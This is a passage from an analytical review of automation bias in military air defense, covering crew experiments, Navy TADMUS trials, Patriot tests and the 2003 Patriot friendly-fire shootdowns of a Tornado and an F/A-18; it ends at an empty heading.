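This evidence deserves considerable weight because it records what professionals did in a job with lethal stakes, after far more exposure to the system than any experiment could give them. The comparison between facilities is weaker because there were only five, and they may have differed in traffic or staffing. The controllers' early responses probably explain much of the result. They were already following the aircraft and judging whether paths would cross, so the alert supported a judgment they were making anyway. They could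 dismiss a false alarm with little effort and did not depend on a true one.

An air-defense operator often sees the label along with the track and may not make such a judgment independently. The controllers' performance is therefore better evidence for keeping people involved in identification than for trusting experience to correct automation bias.

False alarms may do more harm where they are harder to recognize. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa, or about one a day. The controllers' system has more than 11 types of alarm. According to the study, frequent false alerts that sound the same as other alarms could lead controllers to disregard them. A warship's combat information center, where operators hear a mix of alarms and radio calls, could have the same problem.

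### The same label in peace and war

Air defense crews also face a problem that air traffic controllers do not, because a "hostile" label is more likely to be correct once a war begins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a computer labels one in every 1,000 friendly or civilian aircraft hostile and correctly labels every attacker. In peacetime there are no attackers, so every "hostile" label outside an exercise is false, and a crew that learns from experience will learn to disbelieve the label.

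If ten of every 1,000 tracks are attackers after the war begins, the computer will label ten tracks "hostile" correctly and about one incorrectly, so the label is now right about 91% of the time. A crew that still distrusted the label as much as it did in peacetime would let attackers through. A crew that adjusted quickly might see a run of correct labels and stop checking, just as more friendly aircraft began returning from missions with damaged transponders. Months of experience could therefore lead to too little trust at the start of a war and too much a few weeks later.

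This also makes it hard to say whether experience generally raises or lowers automation bias. What operators learn depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft they encounter over those months, and combat can change that mix in a day. Exercises could help by exposing crews to both routine and combat conditions, as long as the simulated attackers don't always arrive where the crew expects them.

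Repeated equipment faults can also distort learning. A crew whose IFF equipment often fails, as it did on the US cruiser *Gettysburg*, may stop treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility. That adjustment is reasonable and could save a friendly aircraft. But crews can also switch to another source, and they may then check that source less because it is the only one they can still use. The automation bias then shifts to the new source.

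### Fighter pilots and automatic recovery

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows how trust can develop among military users. If the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed US Air Force pilots in the first year of a long-term study of the system. Most pilots accepted and trusted it. They based their trust on its record, including the lives it had saved, but also kept what the researchers called a healthy skepticism. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware.

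These pilots had learned about the system from colleagues' stories as well as their own flights. Operators in an air-defense unit could also learn from each other, which would help because each of them rarely discovers an error. If 20 operators each discover one wrong label every 200 watches, the unit discovers about one in the time each operator stands ten watches. An operator who hears about all of them gets 20 times as much evidence as one who learns only from personal experience. This works only if operators report wrong labels that caused no harm and someone passes the reports on.

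The pilots' skepticism is weaker evidence about checking. The recovery system acts in the last moments before a crash, when a pilot has no time to verify its calculation, so pilots have little opportunity to become complacent about checking it, which is the kind of complacency that matters for identification. They could instead come to rely on the system by flying closer to the ground. The interviews gave some hint of this, since a display cue showing when the system was about to act had the potential to change how pilots flew. What pilots say in interviews about their trust may also differ from what they do. The Army aviators' trust ratings, for example, did not predict how much they used their automation.

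None of these studies followed military operators for months while recording how often they checked an aid. The F-16 research covers enough time but measures attitudes rather than behavior. The air traffic research measures behavior but does not follow individual controllers as they gain experience. The experiments designed to study experience are short. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions, and Manzey's students used their aid for two hours at most. Given how errors go undiscovered, it is plausible that six months of quiet watches will make an operator check less than a student does, but this is an extrapolation from the studies.

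An army could use equipment it already has to test whether months of routine watches make operators check less. In a console's training mode, instructors could insert a few wrong labels among ordinary tracks when an operator first qualified and again after three and six months. They would need to record which information the operator opened and then ask what it had shown, because some of Manzey's students opened the right window and still missed the error. Some operators should learn about every wrong label after each watch, while others should receive only the feedback that normal duty provides. If only the first group kept checking, the army would know that the second group's decline came from missing feedback, which it can supply, rather than from the length of the deployment.

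## Do crews catch errors that individuals miss?

Most of the experiments so far tested people alone. Their error rates might be too high for a crew, where someone who is still checking the computer could notice a wrong label that another operator missed. Two experiments tested this directly, one with students and one with professional pilots, and neither found that a second person prevented automation bias.

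### Student pairs at one set of controls

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. The students did the simulated flight task from her other experiment, but in four trials instead of eight. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

In each pair, one student was the pilot and steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

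Pairs and solo students did not differ significantly in either kind of error. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%).

The experiment was large enough to detect a large benefit from a second student. If a student alone misses 31% of unannounced events, and the members of a pair notice events independently, the pair would miss 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10%. Out of six events, the pair would miss 1.3 fewer than the student alone, a difference that an experiment of this size would detect more than nine times in ten. It could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an event, though, so the second student may have helped a little.

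The division of work gave the co-pilot few chances to help. The co-pilot had only ten seconds to look up from the arithmetic, notice a gauge in the red and speak in time for the pilot to respond. When the aid gave a wrong directive, the pilot could press the button before the co-pilot compared the message with the gauge.

Skitka and her colleagues also varied the instructions. Students told that they could verify the aid's directives followed 3.84 wrong ones on average, and those told that they must verify them followed 3.31. Students in a third group were also told that they must verify the directives, and were given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group but still 43% of the wrong directives. Adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen made no difference.

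Skitka concludes that the explanation worked and the order alone did not. The explanation probably helped, but the second and third groups differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which could be due to chance. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A directive from the aid at least reminds people that there is something to verify, but they get no reminder when the aid misses an event.

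### Professional pilots in pairs

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) ran the companion experiment, *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, with two-person crews of professional pilots in a NASA simulator. The crews still made omission and commission errors, and neither training about automation bias nor a prompt to verify reduced them. Even with a colleague beside them, some pilots again remembered cues that would have supported a false engine-fire warning but had never appeared.

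Every flight in this experiment had two pilots, so, as Skitka points out, there was no solo group for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that professional crews make these errors, but not whether they make fewer than a pilot alone. The student experiment did compare crews with individuals, but the students were novices. Together, the two experiments give good reason to doubt that a second person is a reliable safeguard, though they don't prove that trained crews gain nothing from one.

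Larger crews could do better or worse than these pairs. They are more likely to include someone with evidence that contradicts the label, but that person may be further from the decision-maker. Because of the ten-second limit, the student result is also a better guide to how crews handle ballistic missiles than to how they handle a slow aircraft, which they may have several minutes to discuss.

### Who does what in an air-defense crew

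A Patriot battery's crew works in an engagement control station, a shelter mounted on a truck. The crew consists of a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist, who assess whether the battery can engage a track (U.S. Air Forces Central). Identification can be automatic or manual (US Army, *FM-44-15-1*, 1987). When the officer authorizes fire, an enlisted operator launches the missile (US Army, *MOS 14E*, 2019). A battalion normally has six batteries. In the battalion's own control center, a tactical director and an assistant work at two consoles (US Army, *FM 44-100-2*).

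Titles and duties vary more on warships, so the table's last column gives a typical arrangement on US ships with Aegis, the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers.

| Step | Patriot battery | Aegis warship |
|---|---|---|
| Label the track | Computer, or the crew by hand | Computer, or an identification supervisor |
| Recommend an engagement | Computer ranks the threats; the assistant can advise the officer | Anti-air warfare coordinator, using the computer's ranking |
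| Authorize fire | Tactical control officer, within limits set by the battalion | Captain, or the tactical action officer on the captain's behalf |
| Fire | Enlisted operator | Missile system operator |

In a Patriot station, the officer and the assistant see tracks from the same radar, labeled by the same computer. The communications specialist may hear a warning over the radio but isn't assigned to study tracks. The battalion can compare reports from several batteries and from other units, so it may have evidence that the battery lacks. But if the battery sends up an already labeled track, the battalion's agreement may only repeat the label from the battery's computer.

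A warship's combat information center has more sources of information. Its electronic warfare operators can detect signals from an aircraft's own radar, which may reveal its type, and its air controllers talk to friendly pilots. Either group could spot a wrong label without relying on the ship's radar. But the officer who authorizes fire mostly sees a shared display of tracks and labels and depends on others to report the evidence behind them.

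### Three people and one wrong label

Suppose three people check a wrong "hostile" label and each has a 40% chance of missing the error. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). If the same misleading display causes either all of them or none of them to miss the error, all three miss it 40% of the time, as often as one person working alone.

Real crews probably fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the probability that one person misses the error, *n* the number of people, and *s* the share of cases in which they all succeed or fail together. If their errors are independent in the remaining cases, then

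chance that the whole crew misses the error = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *pⁿ*

With *s* at one half, three people miss the wrong label about 23% of the time. Adding a fourth person lowers the miss rate only to 21%, and adding more can never bring it below 20%. Cutting *s* to one quarter lowers the rate for the original three to about 15%. An army would therefore gain more by giving one crew member a separate source of evidence than by adding another person to watch the same display.

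Agreement between sources can also mislead a crew that does not know what the sources have in common. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI models. The AIs misled teams that started with the right answer only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Teams whose own wrong answer matched one AI's failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

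Agreement between two sources deserves weight when they are independent, but two AI models may share training data, and two air-defense displays may share a radar track. A battery crew that sees "hostile" on its own screen and again on Link 16 may take the second label as confirmation when it is the battery's own report coming back through the network.

### When everyone thinks someone else has checked

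People may check less carefully in a crew than they would alone, but the calculation so far assumes they don't. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group, and Skitka cites evidence that it extends to mental work. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski on detecting brief flashes on a screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

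A decline of that size could cancel the benefit of a larger crew. If the presence of others raised each person's chance of missing a wrong label from 40% to 80%, a crew of three would all miss it 51% of the time, even if their errors were independent, compared with 40% for one person working alone. The crew would do no better than that person once each member missed the label about 74% of the time.

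Each person in an air-defense crew can reasonably rely on someone else to check a track. The officer assumes that the assistant examined it before recommending an engagement, and the assistant assumes that the officer will examine it before authorizing one. The battalion assumes that the battery has looked at its own radar, while the battery assumes that the battalion would object if it knew of a friendly flight. Together, these assumptions can leave the track's label unchecked against its height and course.

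Working alongside others can also improve performance. Skitka describes the psychologist Robert Zajonc's theory that the presence of others strengthens a person's dominant response. A crew drilled to compare every "hostile" label with the track might do so more diligently with colleagues watching. But if months of quiet watches have made crew members accept the label by habit, the theory predicts that their colleagues' presence will strengthen that habit.

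Rank creates a further problem, because the person who notices an error may not be the one who can act on it. If only a junior operator has seen contrary evidence, then

chance of stopping the engagement = chance of noticing × chance of speaking up × chance that the officer listens in time

Suppose the operator notices the error 60% of the time, speaks up in half of those cases, and persuades the officer 70% of the time when speaking up. The operator then stops only 21% of the mistaken engagements. In nearly half of those that go ahead, the operator noticed the error but either kept quiet or failed to persuade the officer, though an inquiry might conclude that nobody noticed.

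An operator who doubts the label has several reasons to keep quiet. The officer may have information the operator lacks, and a mistaken objection during a real attack could get people killed. Each may also take the other's silence as agreement with the label. The US Navy calls speaking up firmly in such cases "forceful backup", and the lack of it was a problem on the *Gettysburg*.

### When a second person does help

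Airlines faced the same difficulty and trained crews to overcome it. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that the industry developed crew resource management after accidents in which the crew was at fault. The training teaches captains to use everything their colleagues know, and colleagues to offer it. Medicine and other fields have since adopted it, but its popularity is not evidence that it catches automation errors. The professional crews in Mosier's experiment made such errors decades after airlines began to use two-pilot cockpits.

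Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* reproduces a passage reporting that captains whose crews made fewer operational or procedural errors stated more of their plans aloud, asked for more information, and used more of it in their decisions. Stating a plan gives others something specific to object to. For example, a co-pilot who hears "I'm shutting down the left engine because its temperature is high" can check the temperature. This is only a correlation, and skilled captains might both talk more and make fewer errors for other reasons. Still, the student pairs had no training in communicating this way.

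Checklists can make a second check explicit. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that some airlines require both pilots to confirm each item. It also distinguishes a "do list", which the crew carries out as someone reads it aloud, from a "verification list", which the crew uses to check work it has already done. An air-defense crew could use a short verification list before firing. One person would read the track's height, course and IFF history from the original data, and another would compare them with the label. If both just answered "hostile, confirmed", they would have followed the procedure without checking independently.

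The procedure also has to be short. The Foundation warns that distraction, fatigue and heavy workload can persist in an emergency, along with extreme urgency and anxiety. A crew facing a ballistic missile may have no time to talk, so it would need to decide beforehand which signs would justify a veto. If an aircraft were several minutes away, the officer could ask for one reason to think it was friendly before giving the order.

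Challenge procedures mainly make the operator more likely to speak up and the officer more likely to listen. If each happened 90% of the time in the earlier example, the operator would stop about 49% of the mistaken engagements instead of 21%, without noticing any more of them. The operator notices only 60% of the mistaken engagements, so stopping more than that would require getting better at noticing them. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program that the Army developed for this kind of skill. The program introduces less experienced crew members to the reasoning that experts use in engagement decisions.

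A second person is therefore most likely to catch a wrong label if they have a specific check to make, use evidence that did not produce the label, and reach a judgment before hearing the officer's. They also need enough time and the authority to make the officer answer an objection. Skitka's co-pilots had reliable gauges, but they also had arithmetic to do, little time to speak and no procedure for challenging the pilot. The US Navy's trials of team decision-making more closely resemble a real combat information center, where crew members have different evidence and pass it through a chain of command.

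## What do trials and exercises with serving crews show?

Serving officers and soldiers have worked through air-defense scenarios in Navy simulators and Army equipment tests. These trials have much of what laboratory studies lack, including trained people, a chain of command and tracks that are hard to identify. But their sponsors mostly wanted to know whether a new display, course or software version worked, rather than what crews do when the computer is wrong.

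### The Navy studies its own officers

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program to two opposite errors. In 1987 the *Stark* failed to fire on an attacker, and in 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Changing how readily crews fired could not fix both errors, so the program had to help officers tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

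*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how a ship's captain and tactical action officer made decisions with the displays they already had. In 87% of the exchanges in which they assessed a situation, they matched what they saw to something familiar, and in 12% they worked out a new explanation. They almost always chose a response by recognizing which known tactic fitted the rules of engagement.

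In crowded simulated scenarios, experienced officers made errors that were not caused by a faulty computer. They mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, or misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of what they learned later.

Any of these errors could lead a crew to attack a friendly aircraft. Counting only mistaken engagements in an exercise would not separate these errors from automation bias, even though an officer who misremembers an aircraft's height has forgotten correct information from the display. Holding on to a first assessment is more closely related to automation bias, because an officer who based that assessment on the computer's label would find it hard to correct the label if it were wrong.

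### What the Navy's aid displayed

The program's researchers built an aid for the captain and the tactical action officer. They wanted it to organize data the ship already had and leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The version they tested had seven parts.

| Part of the display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected track's current data, such as speed and height |
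| Track profile | Its height and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Planned actions against it and when to take each one |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to norms | How closely it matched known threats, in colored squares |
| Track priority list | The most important tracks, in order |
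| Alerts list | Recent events that might need attention |

The aid also ranked tracks and assessed the threat they posed. Officers who tried it asked for a way to override the rankings and the threat assessments. In the terms of Rovira's experiment, it was an information aid with a modest decision-aid function.

The basis for assessment was the part of the screen most likely to counter automation bias. It might show, for example, that calling a track a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon, which a friendly aircraft nearby could check. An officer could test the computer's assessment without searching for contrary evidence, but still had to look at that part of the screen.

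### Eight teams with and without the aid

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid with eight expert teams in a medium-fidelity simulator. Each team did two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added to them. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions that involved a large number of tracks, many of them ambiguous, in a short time.

At set points, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five outside experts. Teams with the aid named more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but the difference was small by the end, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the aid were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

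A crew that treated every doubtful track as an attacker would also defend itself promptly against real threats, so better defense does not by itself show better identification. But teams with the aid issued no more warnings and pointed fire-control radars at no more tracks than teams without it, which counts against that explanation. They seem to have noticed threats sooner without becoming more aggressive in general. The measures did not include how often teams attacked friendly or neutral aircraft, so the experiment does not show that the aid would prevent such attacks. Morrison and colleagues argue that the basis for assessment makes them less likely, and officers agreed in their ratings, but the researchers lacked the resources to test any part of the display separately.

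The experiment came close to observing how officers checked information. Once a minute, experts recorded whether the captain and the tactical action officer were attending to the aid, and they were in 66% of these observations. Both used the track summary, track profile and response manager most, so they spent more time on the track's behavior and the planned response than on the list of evidence for and against the assessment.

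These records are too coarse to show whether an officer verified a particular assessment. With one observation a minute, a 15-second check has only a one in four chance of being recorded. An officer looking at the track profile could have been either questioning the threat assessment or planning a shot. Morrison and colleagues also describe no scenario in which the aid gave wrong advice, so even perfect records of attention could not have shown how often officers caught its errors.

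### Training and the aid together

The last TADMUS experiment combined the aid with training. *Application Of Cognitive Load Theory To Develop A Measure* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013) used the experiment to develop a combined score for performance and workload. The participants were 96 Navy officers with nearly ten years of service on average, in 16 crews of six, with roles from captain down to identification supervisor. Eight crews received training, and the captain and tactical action officer in each had the aid. The other eight crews had neither. The researchers could not assign crews at random but tried to balance specialties.

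Johnston and colleagues report that Smith, Johnston and Paris, who discussed the experiment in relation to detecting deceptive threats, found that crews with the training and the aid made better decisions. A crew facing an attacker that tries to look harmless needs to reconsider a reassuring first impression, as it does when a computer wrongly labels a track friendly. But an attacker can fool a crew even when the computer works perfectly, so success against deception is only indirect evidence about automation bias.

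The result also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the aid. Johnston, Paris and Smith's plan for the experiment, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, scheduled two days for crews with training and the aid and one day for the others. The extra time included two and a half hours of computer-based lessons on decision-making, and these crews also used the aid to replay difficult moments from practice scenarios. One such moment came from a rule that a crew must not warn an approaching aircraft until the aircraft has left its own country's airspace. In the Persian Gulf, an aircraft may be close enough to launch a weapon before then. Crews that had discussed this problem beforehand would need less time to decide, with or without the aid.

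The simulation left out some of the conflicting information that matters for automation bias. The aid and the main simulator ran side by side without exchanging data, and when they showed slightly different things, role players dealt with the discrepancy. This kept the scenarios running smoothly, but a crew would need to notice such a discrepancy if one display were wrong. The simulated aircraft also flew the same path whatever the crew did, whereas in real operations an aircraft that turns away after a warning gives the crew new evidence about its intentions.

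When a crew member changed a track's identification, the change appeared on everyone's display. A wrong label on the captain's screen could therefore come from a colleague rather than from the computer, which made the shared displays useful for studying how errors spread.

Two raters read transcripts of what crews said and judged whether each crew had identified and dealt with the most important aircraft correctly and on time. The raters agreed 97% of the time on average. But the transcripts don't show whether an officer silently checked a track's height, or whether one who said "confirmed" had checked anything. The scores for detection and action were for tactical (military) aircraft, so a crew that wrongly threatened an airliner would not necessarily lose points.

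The researchers planned a better measure for one crew member, the tactical action officer. A camera would track the officer's eyes 250 times a second to show which parts of the aid the officer looked at during critical minutes. This could reveal whether the officer looked at contrary evidence before acting, but it might not show whether the officer took it in, since some of Manzey's students looked at the right readings without doing so.

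The trial was too small for a count of mistaken engagements to solve the problem. The eight crews with the aid completed a total of 32 half-hour scenarios. Even if none of them had fired on a friendly aircraft, the true rate could have been as high as about 9% per scenario, or one in every 11 scenarios, using a 95% confidence limit and treating the scenarios as independent.

### Patriot crews in an operational test

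The Army has tested Patriot crews on equipment they would use in combat. After the 2003 shootdowns, it developed software to correct some of the system's faults and spent from fall 2005 to summer 2006 preparing a unit for an operational test. John Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers performed. Hawley reviews the results in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), as part of a history of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users.

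Hawley writes that fratricides, or attacks on friendly forces, and the conditions that produce them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. This matters because a serving unit made the mistakes while using the software meant to prevent them. But the phrase does not include the number of friendly aircraft that crews tracked or engaged, so readers cannot calculate a rate from it or compare it with the laboratory results.

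Hawley reports that the system dropped some tracks and correlated others incorrectly, and that the unit sometimes lost its network connection. If a computer wrongly matches reports from two aircraft, it may label a friendly jet as an attacker, an error the crew might catch by checking the jet's course. But a crew that has lost the network may never receive the report that would have identified a jet as friendly.

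Poor training makes the causes even harder to separate. The unit completed its scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance, and reviews after exercises gave them too little useful feedback. Soldiers who can't interpret a track may follow its label because they have no better basis for a decision. Hawley's description of the test supports the claim that Patriot crews and their equipment together made dangerous errors, but it does not show how much reliance on automation, poor procedures or failed equipment each contributed.

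The test was also supposed to help the Army judge a new battalion-level fire coordination center, modeled partly on a warship's combat information center. The center would give more people a view of the battle before anyone fired, but it had to work fast enough to stop ballistic missiles. Because the unit was badly prepared, the test was a poor guide to whether the center helped. A disappointing result could mean that the extra people had failed to catch errors, or that they had not yet learned their jobs.

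Hawley's most important finding is that no test before 2003 verified that operators would compensate when Patriot classified a track wrongly. The Army knew that these errors occurred and assumed that operators would compensate for them. It therefore hadn't measured how often crews act on a wrong label, which is the most important measure of automation bias. Testers tended to treat soldiers' performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. Hawley points out that soldiers who are new to a system may not know what they are missing, so their answers can't show whether they would catch its errors.

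### What Patriot soldiers think of the risk

More than a decade later, soldiers who worked with Patriot ranked automation bias near the bottom of a list of eight problems that could harm a mission. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019) and asked them to rank the problems by potential harm, with 8 the most harmful. Automation bias averaged 3.0. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, at 6.9.

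Most of the soldiers said that Army training emphasized the consequences of automation bias in firing decisions so heavily that they would not simply defer to the system. This is an encouraging sign that awareness of the problem had spread since 2003, but it is weak evidence about behavior, because Skitka's students were also warned and many still followed wrong directives. The more experienced Patriot soldiers said that operators could still rely too much on the system in other ways, and knew that long periods at the console could make this worse.

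The ranking may also understate automation bias because the categories overlap. Soldiers explained that an operator who doesn't understand the system may fail to recognize a fault and assume that the computer is right. If so, automation bias would be involved in some of the harm they attributed to poor understanding, which they ranked first.

Most soldiers were not very worried about track identification, as long as crews followed procedures. Those who ranked it as a low concern trusted the redundancy in the process, since no soldier has to identify a track alone. That redundancy protects a crew only if the checks are independent.

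Patriot evaluations often score outcomes, such as destroying an incoming missile or avoiding fratricide. A crew that accepts a correct label without checking it gets the same score as one that verifies it. Soldiers disagreed about whether evaluators could observe a crew's situational awareness directly or had to infer it. Drzymala and colleagues recommend measuring the skills behind a decision, which would let trainers correct a crew that reached the right answer by luck.

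### Crews that expect something to happen

People in an exercise know that observers are present, so they may check more carefully than on an ordinary watch. They also expect an attack, which may make them more willing to believe a "hostile" label. And a mistaken decision to fire kills nobody. These influences push in different directions, so no simple correction can turn the number of mistakes in an exercise into a prediction for combat.

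Exercises also leave out the long quiet periods that might weaken checking. According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment, but rarely monitor the system for long periods before deployment. A half-hour scenario full of threats may be a good test of a crew under heavy workload, but it is little evidence of how the same crew would perform in the eleventh hour of an uneventful watch. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2004 that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Any wrong label in an exercise would also have to be unbriefed, because a crew that expects a trick will look for it.

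The designer of an exercise also influences its rate of friendly fire. Suppose a crew fires on 30% of the friendly aircraft that its computer labels hostile and on no other friendly aircraft. If the computer mislabels 5 of 100 friendly aircraft, the crew will fire on an average of 1.5. If the designer breaks more transponders and the computer mislabels 20, the crew will fire on an average of 6, even though it relies on the label equally in both exercises.

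A better trial would give matched crews the same friendly aircraft on the same course, with the computer labeling it hostile for half the crews and leaving it unidentified for the rest. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second fired on it, the wrong label would have raised the firing rate by about 30 percentage points. Poor procedures and ordinary misjudgment would affect both groups, and working equipment would give both the same evidence that the aircraft was not hostile. Recording what each operator looked at would show whether those who fired had missed that evidence or had seen it and trusted the label anyway.

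## Do the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 match the laboratory findings?

In the Iraq war of 2003, US Patriot crews faced real computer errors rather than ones planted by an experimenter. Of their eleven engagements, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft. Three aircrew died in those two shootdowns. Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, concluded that automation bias helped cause them. The published evidence for this bias is stronger for the Army, which trained the crews, than for the operators themselves.

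### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radar. The crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and launched. The interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

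The computer had applied its rules correctly. It classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

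According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, also puts the aircraft one minute's flying time from the battery. Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because its members had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board believed the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed.

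The Patriot crew had few other ways to identify the aircraft. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes.

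The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means cut off from the battalion rather than firing automatically. The Ministry does not name Patriot's operating mode in its summary, but it describes the crew as deciding to launch.

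The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed those rules and had not been negligent. The Army did not discipline anyone.

### A missile that did not exist

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that, in response to the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the track again.

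On April 2, the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director in the battalion's control center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

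Central Command's account differs on what the battalion intended. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's investigators as saying that two batteries reported an incoming missile and that the command center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If the staff meant to fire, they acted on a label that wrongly identified the jet as a missile, but if the director meant only to get ready, the mistake was about what the machine would do next. Skitka's students could not have made the mistake about the machine's next action, because nothing happened in their task until they pressed a button.

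The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley (2007) and the Defense Science Board (2005) wrote that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that interference had created the track. A jet flies much lower and more slowly than a ballistic missile, so checking the track's height and speed might have exposed a misclassified jet. If interference created the track, the display may have shown a believable height and speed for a missile that was not there. The agreement between two batteries would then have been false reassurance if the same interference had affected both.

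An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Its members believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an aircraft. White's father, an Air Force veteran who flew in Vietnam, also opposed punishing anyone, according to a 2004 news report in the AI Incident Database.

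### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On March 24, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, the Associated Press reported, citing Central Command. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the Americans in the aircraft thought the battery was an enemy missile system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing a missile.

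*Air Defense* (2003), from the military news site StrategyPage, claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. No official account described here confirms this. If it is true, nobody was at the console to show automation bias, and the battery's behavior that day is evidence only about the machine.

### How well do the incidents fit?

The table applies the three conditions for recognizing automation bias in a shootdown.

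| | Tornado | F/A-18 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the automation fail? | Yes, it labeled a jet as a missile | Yes, it reported a missile that did not exist | Unclear |
| Was contrary information available? | Very little within a minute | Disputed | Unknown |
| Did the operator follow it or fail to check? | The crew queried IFF, then followed the label | The battalion acted on the report, but may not have meant to fire | Unknown |

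The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check the computer's label, but only with an IFF query, and the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft as a missile. The crew could still have watched the flight path for longer. But an apparent missile was approaching its position, and its training had not covered false alarms, so firing was at most a mild commission error.

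The F/A-18 shootdown matches the laboratory findings better in one respect, because the batteries and the battalion accepted a false report, as students accepted false directives. The match is worse at the last step, an automatic launch that, in Hawley's account, no one had decided on. His account fits the broader finding that an aid's errors do more harm when more of the task is automated. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers but left a person to authorize the shot.

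There is too little evidence about the F-16 to apply the test. The pilot may have followed a warning display that misidentified the radar, or may have chosen not to wait, knowing only that some radar had locked on.

### Hawley's diagnosis

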